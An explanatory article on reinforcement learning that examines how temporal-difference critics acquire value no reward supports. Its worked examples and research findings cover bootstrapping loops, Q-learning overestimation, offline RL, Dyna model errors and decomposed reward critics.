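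In a corridor of 100 rooms with a reward of 1 at the exit and γ = 0.99, the first room's true value is 0.37. If the expected TD error is −0.01 in every room, the critic values the last room at 1.01 instead of 1 and the first at 1.004 instead of 0.37. No reward supports nearly two thirds of the first room's estimated value, and the estimates hardly reflect the distance to the exit. Someone who checked the rooms one at a time would find only the same small error in each.

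If the errors were independent from room to room, with the same typical size but random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave the first room's value wrong by about 0.07. Errors biased in one direction add up, and the max in Q-learning creates such a bias because it tends to pick whichever action the critic currently overrates. This is a problem in both deep and offline learning.

A learner that cannot tell all the states apart may be unable even to measure ρ. Sutton and Barto construct two worlds that produce the same stream of observations and rewards, so no amount of data would show the learner which one it was in. The first world has two states, and the second has three, two of which look identical. If the critic stores 0 everywhere, the expected TD error is 0 at every state in the first world, but in the second it is 1 at one of the lookalike states and −1 at the other.

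### When unsupported value grows

In the loop, unsupported value could persist but never increase, because each state had its own entry in a table. Large systems instead use function approximation, computing values from a limited set of shared weights, often in a neural network. Updating one state's value also changes the values of others.

Sutton and Barto's simplest example has two states and one weight, w. The value of the first state is w and the value of the second is 2w. The first always leads to the second, with no reward. The TD error on that step is 2γw − w, so an update at the first state gives

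w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

The update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. Suppose w starts at 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The estimated values of the first and second states are then 10 and 20, so the update raises w to 10.98. This brings the first state's value closer to its old target, but it also raises the second state's value to 21.96, which makes the TD error larger. After 50 such updates, w is about 1,070, although the environment has never given a reward and the correct value of w is 0. A smaller learning rate would slow the growth but not stop it.

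The example depends on updating only the first state. If the agent also updates the second state, and leaving that state ends the episode with no reward, the TD error for that step is −2w. The second state's value changes twice as fast as w, so this update subtracts 4αw. One pass through both states raises w from 10 to 10.98, then lowers it to 6.59, and w falls below 0.1 within 12 episodes.

Updating both states does not always stop w from growing. In a variant by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, the second state usually leads back to itself and ends the episode only with probability ε. Each update sets w to the value that best fits both targets, weighting the two states equally. This multiplies w by γ(6 − 4ε)/5. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the factor is about 1.11, so w grows without limit. An agent following these transitions would spend, on average, ten steps in the second state for every one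 in the first. Weighting the fit in that proportion changes the factor to about 0.92, and w shrinks toward 0.

Baird's counterexample shows the same failure in a complete world with seven states, no rewards and γ at 0.99. The critic evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but the agent collecting the data moves there only one time in seven and otherwise moves at random to one of the other six. The critic has eight weights, one for each state and one shared by all of them. It estimates the value of each of the first six states as the shared weight plus twice the state's own weight, and the value of the seventh as twice the shared weight plus the state's own weight. Updates at the first six states therefore raise the shared weight, which raises the target for those updates, much as in the example with w and 2w.

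Setting all eight weights to 0 would give the correct values, but from other starting points the weights can diverge at any positive learning rate. They also diverge when the programmer replaces samples with exact averages and updates all seven states together, so chance is not the cause. The method converges if it updates states in proportion to how often the evaluated policy would visit them.

These failures arise from a combination of function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy training, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Off-policy training means learning from a different mix of transitions than the evaluated policy would produce. If only two of the three conditions are present, instability can be avoided. The triad does not cover every danger. Contrived neural networks can diverge in other ways, and Daley and colleagues' two-state example diverged because of the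 way it delayed credit, even though each state had its own table entry.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one of the first TD learners, may have had values that no reward supported. It scored a position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. In the version that learned by generalisation, the program played against another copy of itself. After each full move, it adjusted the score of the earlier position towards the result of a search from the later one.

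Sutton and Barto recount that Samuel gave the program no reward for winning and did not treat final positions specially. Instead, he fixed a large weight on piece advantage, which compares how many pieces the two sides have, and let the program adjust the other weights. Samuel recognised that the program could make its scores perfectly consistent by giving every position the same score. The fixed weight made this less likely, but the adjustable weights could still cancel its effect.

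Samuel's program sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play. He restored its progress by resetting the largest weight to zero, and believed that this moved the program out of a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change would improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that the scores may instead have become consistent with one another while having little to do with winning.

Nobody can now tell which explanation is right. In a 1980 draft epilogue to *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel wrote that this kind of learning soon reached a plateau, and that the program played the middle game surprisingly well but the opening and endgame badly. He blamed the program's need to credit or debit all its weights "more or less" indiscriminately, and its lack of access to how experts think. He did not mention the missing reward in his diagnosis.

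Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the 1990s, also learned by playing itself and moved each position's value towards the next one's, but it received a reward for winning. After about 300,000 games, its first version played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, with almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because TD-Gammon also used a neural network, played a different game and had far more computing power.

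### A drug that adds to the error

In Samuel's program, no reward tied the values to the result of the game. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, examined a different failure, in which rewards are present but the learner's error signal never reaches zero. The model assumes that dopamine carries the TD error and that drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly. On a step that delivers the drug, the error becomes

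δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

D is the extra dopamine from the drug. The max keeps the error from falling below D, so every dose raises the value of the state before it, however high that value already is. If the drug only added D to the ordinary error, it would be equivalent to a slightly larger reward. V(s) would rise until the ordinary error was −D, and learning would stop.

In simulations of choice between a drug and another reward, Redish gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.5, once the state had reached its normal value, each dose would add 0.0125 to it, so 80 doses would add 1. Bootstrapping then passes the increase to earlier states, mixed with the value that came from the reward.

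The simulated agents chose the drug more often with experience, but less often when the alternative reward was larger. They also used less of the drug as its cost rose, though the drop was only about half as steep as for natural rewards. Economists find a similar pattern in drug users, who respond to price, but only weakly.

Blocking depends on a predicted reward producing no error, so the model predicts no blocking with a drug that always produces an error.

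According to Redish's later review, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007) and found normal blocking with cocaine. A second test also went against the model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (2010), Marks, Kearns and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever will keep gaining value, because even a small dose produces a positive error, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

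Redish replies that most animals that take drugs never become addicted, so the model may describe only a minority. A 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues closely matches this reply, though it used a different drug from the failed tests. All their rats showed blocking with food and most showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking with it. Redish's reply also narrows the theory considerably, because the original equation should apply to any animal whose dopamine rises in this way.

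Punishment is another difficulty for the model. If a painful shock comes with the drug, r becomes strongly negative, but the error still cannot fall below D, so the model predicts that immediate punishment has no effect even on a new user. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, which presents a later model that does produce blocking, points out that animals become insensitive to such harm only after prolonged drug use.

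Redish did not believe that the values really grow without limit, and showed that the simulations behaved similarly if each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective, a change that keeps every value finite. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still calls a persistent positive error a leading hypothesis for why drug cues become so powerful, though in its version the response to a cue approaches a maximum.

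### What removes unsupported value

Discounting reduces unsupported value on every pass through a loop. A chance of exiting the loop has the same effect, since discounting is equivalent to a chance that the episode ends. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance at each step of leaving the loop and ending the episode with no reward, the two values of 10 fall below 0.1 after 44 sweeps of expected updates, even when γ is 1.

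Lowering γ is a crude remedy because it also shrinks the value that rewards do support. In the 100-room corridor, the first room is worth 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9. It is better to let the agent reach real outcomes, provided the updates include the steps that lead to them. In the example with w and 2w, a single step out of the second state lowered w by more than the previous step had raised it.

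The value assigned to a terminal state also has to be right. Most software sets it to 0, but *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) shows that this can train a robot to fail. For example, if every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100, so falling over and ending the episode looks better.

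Kobayashi trained simulated agents to balance a double pendulum after shifting all the rewards below zero. When endings had the usual value of 0, two learning algorithms both scored about 36. A method that deliberately undervalued endings raised their scores to about 6,020 and 8,130, but it did slightly worse than the usual method on one version of an arm-reaching task with negative rewards. If falling over really did end all future penalties, 0 would be the correct value and the problem would be in the rewards. The 0 counts as unsupported value only when the ending is an artefact of training and the penalties would otherwise continue.

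Longer returns, including those with a high λ, also help by making the unsupported values decay faster. In the loop with γ at 0.99, a ten-step return multiplies the values by 0.904 per sweep instead of 0.99, so they fall below 0.1 after 46 sweeps instead of 459. When γ is 1 and the loop has no exit, longer returns don't help, because they still bootstrap from a stored value of 10. A Monte Carlo learner would never make an update there, because the episode never ends.

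Returns can also be too long. On the task with the weak car, Sutton and Barto found that four-step returns gave the best early results, ahead of both shorter and much longer ones. In lecture slides, Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison treats each part of the deadly triad as a matter of degree. Programmers can bootstrap less by using longer returns or a target network, a separate copy of the critic that supplies the targets and changes more slowly. They can also use larger networks, which generalise less between unlike states, and control which stored experiences the critic learns from.

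Training the critic to minimise its squared TD errors can create value that no reward supports. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a start state leads with equal probability to a good state, which always gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which always gives 0. With no discounting, the correct values are 0.5, 1 and 0, and ordinary TD learning finds them. Minimising the average squared TD error instead gives the good state 0.75 and the bad state 0.25, although no reward ever follows the bad state. These values halve the average squared error, from 1/8 to 1/16, because they reduce the unavoidable error on the step out of the start state.

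Gradient-TD methods reduce a different quantity, the part of the expected TD error that the critic's features can represent. Unlike ordinary TD updates, they follow the true gradient of that quantity, so they remain stable under off-policy training. They need a second set of weights and roughly twice the computation. On Baird's counterexample, one such method quickly brought this error close to zero, but after 1,000 steps the measured error in the values themselves was still almost 2. The two-state loop helps explain why. If every state had a value of 2 and no reward followed, the expected TD error at γ = 0.99 would be only −0.02, leaving the critic very little to learn from.

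Emphatic-TD methods instead reweight the updates to imitate the visits that the evaluated policy would make. In theory they reach the correct values on Baird's counterexample, but Sutton and Barto found that the updates varied so much from run to run that consistent results were almost impossible to get.

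## Unsupported value in trained systems

The empty loop and the diverging examples were small environments built to show a fault. Larger systems acquire unsupported value in ordinary training, through the max operator in Q-learning, gaps in a fixed dataset, or errors in a learned model.

Researchers measure unsupported value with rollouts, in which the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The unsupported value is Q(s, a) minus the average return over many rollouts. The rollouts must follow the policy that the critic is meant to evaluate, because random exploratory moves would lower the returns and make the unsupported value look larger than it is.

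### The best-looking of ten worthless actions

Suppose state X offers ten actions. Each ends the episode with a random reward that averages 0, so each has a correct value of 0. After a few tries, the critic's estimates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.7. They average 0, but Q-learning's target for the step into X uses only the largest. With γ at 0.9 and no reward on the way, the target for the state before X is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Once that state's value reaches 0.72, the target for the state before it is about 0.65.

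When several actions are equally good, chance errors in their estimated values decide which looks best, and at least one nearly always looks better than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The largest estimate is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. If every earlier state also has ten such actions, the average overestimate at each state is 0.82 plus the discounted overestimate from the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total approaches 0.82/(1 − 0.9), or about 8.2, over successive steps back, although the average reward is 0 everywhere.

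Overestimation can also occur without random rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the exact values of ten equally good actions, using a different set of sampled states for each action. The data had no noise, but the curves were slightly wrong between the samples, and at almost every state the highest of the ten was above the true value.

van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, shows what an agent might do with such values. A simulated roulette player can make any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average and returns the player to the same table, so the best choice is to walk away, which is worth $0. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A player who trusted these numbers would never leave the table.

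The table state leads back to itself, like the empty loop. With γ at 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n on the nth update, ten times as many updates would remove only about 11 per cent of the excess, even with no new noise. A learning rate that shrank more slowly brought the estimated value of the bets down to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

A large overestimate does no harm if it is the same everywhere, because the agent still ranks its actions correctly. *ADDQ* (2025) points out that local differences in overestimation mislead the agent.

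### Double Q-learning

Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to say what that action is worth, so a lucky error counts twice. Double Q-learning separates the two jobs. It keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each experience to update one of them, chosen at random. An update to A lets A pick the action but takes the value from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

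Here a* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to A. In the example with ten actions, a* is still the one with an estimate of 0.8 in A. But B was trained on different rewards, and its estimate for that action is 0 on average.

Double Q-learning can also underestimate values. If one of ten actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and A picks the right one 70 per cent of the time, B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.7 instead of 1. This caused no significant problem in the roulette game, where the values of the bets approached the correct ones much faster than with Q-learning. On a small grid with very noisy rewards, van Hasselt found that double Q-learning chose clearly better routes than Q-learning, even though its value for the starting square was not much more accurate.

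Overestimation also appears in large neural networks. DQN is a Q-learning system that DeepMind trained to play Atari video games from the screen. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its average value estimates with the discounted returns the trained agent earned, and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. In Pong, the overestimation was slight and DQN still played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose to extreme levels.

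Double DQN changes only how DQN calculates its target value. The current network picks the next action, and the target network, an older copy, supplies that action's value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that overestimated values had been harming play, although scores fell in some games, such as Centipede.

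An older copy of a network shares many of the current network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trains two sets of Q-values, each on its own random samples of experience, and uses each set to compute the other's targets. This method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated values less. The two sets still share most of one network, so they are less independent than the two tables in the original Double Q-learning.

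### Actions missing from the data

An agent that keeps gathering experience can correct some of its overestimates. It tries the overrated action, receives less reward than expected, and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try actions to test its estimates.

Suppose that on every recorded visit to a certain room, the agent went left and received a reward of 1. The neural network also produces a value for going right, which was never tried there, and estimates it at 5. With γ at 0.9, the target for a step into the room is then 4.5 instead of 0.9. The data contain nothing to correct this estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) adds that raising the values of similar actions can also raise the estimate, so the estimates may grow without limit. When the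 agent acts, it goes to the room and turns right, regardless of what is there.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of unsupported value in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. They trained a standard actor-critic method on recordings of an expert policy controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot's returns were negative, but its estimated values grew so large that Kumar and colleagues plotted their logarithms. More recordings did not close the gap between estimated values and returns, so this was not ordinary overfitting to a small dataset.

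Double Q-learning does little about this problem, because the second network must also extrapolate to the untried action. Gulcehre and colleagues trained Double DQN offline on Atari recordings and then ran it for 100 episodes. They squared the amount by which each estimate exceeded the actual return, counting underestimates as 0. Overestimation was severe, especially when they removed part of the data. It was far smaller in a critic that estimated the value of the recorded policy, because that critic uses the next action from the recordings instead of taking a maximum over actions. The two methods scored about the same with all the data, and the second did better only when data were scarce.

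Most offline methods alternate between estimating values and improving the policy, using the same data each time. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) argues that the repetition itself is harmful. It treats the critic's error at each state and action as an extra reward, much like the difference between the implied reward and the real one. If the errors stay roughly the same between rounds, each improvement moves the policy towards states and actions where the errors are large and positive.

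In one example, a grid has one good square, which always gives a reward of 1, and many bad squares, whose rewards average −0.5 but vary widely. In a limited dataset, a few bad squares look good by chance. The first policy improvement helps, but later ones send the agent towards these squares.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tracked 1,000 state-action pairs during training on HalfCheetah and ran three rollouts from each. The critic that had guided the policy overestimated the policy's returns. They then trained new critics from scratch on separately collected data to evaluate the same policies, and these critics did not have the upward bias. Their squared errors still grew as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour. An unfamiliar policy is therefore hard to evaluate in any case, but the upward bias comes from repeatedly optimising the policy against the errors of one dataset.

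A simple remedy is to estimate the recorded policy's values, improve on that policy once, and stop. On recordings of a moderately skilled hopping robot, this scored 83, compared with 54 for a similar method that kept alternating between estimation and improvement. On recordings of HalfCheetah moving at random, it scored 7 and the alternating method scored 16. Random behaviour covers more of the possible actions, so the errors are smaller, and improving a random policy only once gains little.

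### Pessimism and support constraints

Another approach is to keep untried actions out of the target. Kumar and colleagues limited the policy to actions that the recorded policy took with at least some minimum probability, which they call a support constraint. This is looser than imitation. A learner that has to match the action frequencies of a nearly random policy stays nearly random too, whereas a learner under a support constraint can choose the best recorded action every time. A high threshold rules out good but rare actions, and a low one lets in actions with hardly any data.

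Pessimistic methods lower the values of actions that appear rarely or never in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method of this kind, also raises the values of recorded actions.

Both ideas are still in use in 2026, often together. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates. Before computing a target, they shift the next action slightly in the direction that raises this lower estimate. They also penalise the policy for actions that are unlikely in the recordings.

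Adding the pessimistic step to TD3+BC, an older method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, raised the total score on 17 benchmark tasks from 851 to 1,254. Adding it to a stronger method raised the total from 1,339 to 1,429. On seven tasks designed to be closer to real applications, the gain over TD3+BC was only about 4 per cent, and performance on one task fell.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates with actual returns in rollouts from 1,000 states. The table gives the average gap and the score for two datasets, one from HalfCheetah and one from a four-legged robot in a large maze.

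| Method | HalfCheetah, error | HalfCheetah, score | Maze, error | Maze, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 132.9 | 48.3 | 110.9 | 0.2 |
| CQL | 36.2 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| TD3+BC with the pessimistic step | 17.5 | 46.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the pessimistic step removed most of the error, but the score fell slightly. In the maze, the method with this step had almost the same error as CQL but scored four times as high. The size of the error is a poor guide to how well an agent will act, which makes sense if performance depends on how the error differs between actions.

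These results show that large value errors still occur in recent offline methods, but they come from one group's comparison and are not enough to rank the whole field. Disagreement between two critics is also an imperfect warning of such errors, because networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same wrong value.

### States that exist only in a model

Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990, makes better use of limited experience by adding simulated steps. The agent learns a model from its real steps, uses the model to generate further transitions, and updates its Q-values from both. If the model is wrong, a simulated step may lead to a state that does not exist. That state still has a Q-value, either an arbitrary starting value or one generalised from other states, and the agent can never visit the state to correct it.

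Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues call these values hallucinated in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020). Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated states makes it harder to learn a good policy. States that the agent can reach but rarely visits cause the same problem, because their values have rarely been corrected.

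Aminmansour and colleagues tested the hypothesis in BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre and a border of squares around the edge that the agent can never enter. A neural network that has learned that "west" moves the agent one square to the left would probably predict the same move beside the border. They built this flaw into an otherwise perfect model and started every value at 1.

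Suppose γ is 0.9 and a square next to the border is 20 steps from the goal, so its correct value is about 0.14. A simulated step west ends in a border square with a value of 1, which gives a target of 0.9. If the agent actually tries to go west and stays where it is, the value of going west falls towards 0.81, but the next simulated step raises it again.

The experiment compared four versions of Dyna. Successor models simulate forwards from an observed state, and predecessor models simulate backwards to states that might have led to it. One-step updates bootstrap from the neighbouring state, while multi-step updates use an n-step return along the whole simulated path.

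| Version | Where the target's stored value comes from | Result in BorderWorld |
|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | The next simulated state | Fails |
| Multi-step successor | The last simulated state on the path | Fails |
| One-step predecessor | The following state, which is often simulated | Fails |
| Multi-step predecessor | The observed state where the backward path began | Succeeds |

Each agent took 250,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The three failing versions collected some reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, they assigned high values to the reachable squares near the border, although the only reward was in the centre. Agents that came close to the border kept heading for it instead of the goal.

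A fifth agent simulated only one step backwards from each observed state. It also bootstrapped only from observed states, and it succeeded too, so multi-step updates were not essential.

A backward model can predict a nonexistent state as easily as a forward model can, but that state receives a value instead of supplying one. When values are stored in a table, a wrong value for a state that the agent never enters or uses as a target does not affect its behaviour. This protection is incomplete, because the model may also wrongly predict that a real state leads to the observed one. That state then receives an unsupported value, but the agent can visit it and correct the value.

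BorderWorld combined a deliberate flaw with misleading starting values, so it shows that hallucinated values can ruin learning but not how often they do. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore ran the same methods, with models learned from data, on three standard tasks: Catcher, Puddleworld and Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole. Multi-step predecessor did best on all three. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three versions that had failed in BorderWorld did worse than Q-learning without a model, but two of them beat it on Cartpole. The agent that simulated only one step back also did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, so part of the multi-step version's advantage there probably comes from passing rewards back faster.

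Letting the model keep learning did not remove the problem. An agent that pursues a hallucinated high value collects data where the model is wrong, which may correct the model. A hallucinated low value keeps the agent away, so the model never gets the data that could correct it.

Aminmansour and colleagues evaluated their agents by the reward the agents collected and by maps of their values, but did not compare those values with rollouts. A rollout can't start from a border square, but it could start from the real square beside it. In the worked example, the critic assigns a value of 0.9 to going west, but an agent that keeps walking into the border receives 0.

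Checking value estimates against rollouts is harder for offline systems outside simulation, which learn from recordings because trying actions out is slow or unsafe. A rollout also measures only how far an estimate exceeds the return. If the estimate is 0.9 and the return is 0, the estimate could equally have been too high by chance or have relied on an action that was never tried.

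## Critics that keep a separate value for each reward

A rollout can show that a value is too high, but not which expected reward is missing, because the critic stores only a total. A component critic stores a separate value for each kind of reward. The total reward has to be a weighted sum of components, such as food and water, and the critic has to receive each component separately:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

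The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the returns break down in the same way. For any fixed policy,

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the expected return when only component i counts. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a short proof. The agent learns every component with the ordinary TD rule, where a′ is the next action:

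Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The rule still bootstraps, but it passes back a labelled value for each reward instead of one total. The reward weights do not appear in the rule, so a programmer can change them after training. The Reward Bases model of dopamine is a critic of this kind.

### The corridor with two values per room

In the mixed version of the three-room corridor, the exit again gives food, water and food in the first three episodes, and this time it gives water in a fourth. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the stored values are as follows, with food first and water second.

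| Episode | Exit gives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | Water | 0, 0 | 0.225, 0 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| 3 | Food | 0.10125, 0 | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.625, 0.25 |
| 4 | Water | 0.15188, 0.10125 | 0.39375, 0.225 | 0.3125, 0.625 |

Each pair adds up to the single value that the ordinary critic stored after the same episode. The agent now stores these shares in its own table, whereas before only an outside observer could track them. If food and water are equally likely and the learning rate shrinks over time, A's food and water values each settle at 0.405.

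Keeping separate values also solves the problem of the thirsty agent at the fork. Room A leads to food and room D, on the other branch, leads to water, so their stored (food, water) values are (0.81, 0) and (0, 0.729). When the agent is full but thirsty, the weight on food drops to 0 and the weight on water stays at 1, which gives weighted values of 0 for A and 0.729 for D. The agent turns towards D at once, whereas with an ordinary critic it first made three wasted trips to the food.

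### Which next action each component learns from

The update needs a next action, a′. A fixed policy supplies it, but an agent that is still looking for the best policy has to choose it. There are at least two natural ways to do this. Each component can bootstrap on its own best action, or all of them can bootstrap on the action with the highest total value.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show what goes wrong with the first choice in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can stay where it is, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2, and reaching either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If γ is 0.9, the component for each goal gives staying a value of 0.9, calculated as if the agent will go to that component's goal on the next step.

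| Action | Goal 1 component | Goal 2 component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore stays, and because the values are the same on the next step, it never moves and never receives a reward. Each component's value is correct for an agent pursuing that goal alone, but the total is too high because the agent can't pursue both. In general, the sum of the components' best values is at least as large as the best total value, and it is larger whenever no single policy is best for every component.

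This produces unsupported value even without noise, missing data or a faulty model. Random exploration does not fix it, because staying looks clearly better than the other actions, not tied with them. Lowering γ helps, since with two equal goals staying looks best only when γ is above 0.5.

The problem disappears if both components bootstrap on the jointly chosen action. Suppose the agent breaks the tie between the goals in favor of goal 1. Staying is then worth 0.9 from goal 1 and 0 from goal 2. The total of 0.9 is less than the value of going to goal 1, which is 1, so the agent goes there. An agent that starts with the faulty table also recovers. With a learning rate of 1, each update of the stay action multiplies its total by 0.9, and after six updates the total has fallen below 1, to about 0.96.

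Laroche and colleagues prove that with this choice the total converges to the correct values of the best policy, provided every component critic receives the full state. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for repeated exact updates. In practice, designers often give each critic only the part of the state that its own reward depends on, and the guarantee then no longer applies. For example, a critic for one fruit that receives no information about the other fruits cannot reliably predict where the agent will go next.

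A third option is to assume that the agent will act at random from the next state onwards. All the components then evaluate the same policy, so their total is exact for that policy and no agent gets stuck in this way. But the agent isn't meant to follow that policy, and the assumption makes it too cautious. For example, it overestimates the danger of crossing a bridge because it assumes it will move at random on the way across.

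Laroche and colleagues tested all three in a maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two wandering ghosts, using one critic per fruit position. Each fruit gave a reward of 1 and each collision with a ghost gave a reward of −10. When each critic used its own best action, with γ at 0.9, the player walked to the centre of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. When the critics used the joint action with the same γ, the player performed almost perfectly, although the critics did not see the full state. The random-policy version did fairly well but rarely ate all the fruit.

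When the critics used their own best actions with γ lowered to 0.4, the player also did very well, since heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. But this success was fragile, because a low γ makes the value of a distant fruit so small that noise in the rewards hides it. The joint-action version did better even when its noise had a hundred times the variance.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

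Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had already studied the choice of next action in 2003. They examined when component critics reach the best policy under Q-learning and under SARSA, a TD method that bootstraps on the action the agent actually takes next. Each critic had to see the full state.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement to make learning faster. A network with several outputs, called heads, learns one set of action values per component, and the agent acts on the sum. The value of one particular fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether the fruit is still there. The total value depends on the positions of all the fruits at once, which is much harder to learn.

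The test task was a 10-by-10 grid with five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. The ten-headed network learned clearly better than DQN, even though the two used the same network and differed only in where they applied the error. In the standard version of the architecture, each head bootstraps on its own best action, but the best results here came from heads that evaluated random behaviour.

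On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the architecture scored 25,304 points from the game's normal start and 23,770 from random points in human games. Human scores on the same two tests were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier systems had scored 6,673 and 2,251. The agent learned nearly 1,800 small value tables, each for reaching one location on a map. To value a pellet, ghost or fruit, it multiplied the table for the object's location by the object's worth.

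The programmers also helped the agent a good deal by extracting the objects from the screen, setting a large penalty for touching a ghost, and specifying which table belonged to which object. The object extraction alone explains little of the agent's score, because a standard actor-critic method with similar input scored only 2,423. A separate result of 999,990 points, the highest the game can display, is weaker evidence about component values, because that agent also memorised and replayed action sequences that had completed a level.

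Simply adding the values together did not produce the best score. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost penalties outweighed them and the agent had trouble finishing the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the summed values of the point-scoring objects before adding the ghost values. The agent no longer acted on the expected return of any single reward function, but the separate tables were still as easy to read.

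### Reward bars and a hidden fear

Zoe Juozapaitis and other researchers at Oregon State University later used component values to explain decisions. For each action, they drew one bar per kind of reward. Comparing the bars for two actions shows what the agent expects to gain and lose by choosing one over the other. At the fork, the bars would show 0.81 of food on one side and 0.729 of water on the other, while an ordinary critic would show only that the first side is slightly better.

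Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether such bars help people with no training in AI. They recruited 124 people to watch an agent play a simple strategy game, in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Its critic had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps (pictures of which parts of the input mattered most), both, or neither.

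People who saw reward bars described the agent's decision-making better afterwards than people who did not (p = 0.012). Saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086). Neither explanation reliably helped people predict what the agent would do next. At one decision point, everyone who saw only the reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the agent's own health mattered and the bars did not show it.

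The reward bars also revealed a fault. After training, the agent never attacked its own side unless it had no other option, yet its bars predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it attacked enemies. The agent had learned by SARSA while still exploring, so its critic still included the expected penalties for random attacks on friendly units that it no longer made. In a single total, these penalties would only have made some values lower. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

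### Component critics with an actor

In an actor-critic system, the actor supplies the next action, so all the components automatically evaluate the same policy. MacGlashan and colleagues build on this by giving the critic one output per reward component, training each output on its own reward, and using the weighted sum to improve the policy.

Many actor-critic methods train two critics and use the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. The order in which components are combined matters here too. Suppose one critic gives component values of 3 and 1, and the other gives 1 and 2. Their totals are 4 and 3, so the lower estimate is 3. Taking the lower value for each component separately gives 1 and 1, which total 2. MacGlashan and colleagues instead use all the component values from whichever critic has the lower total.

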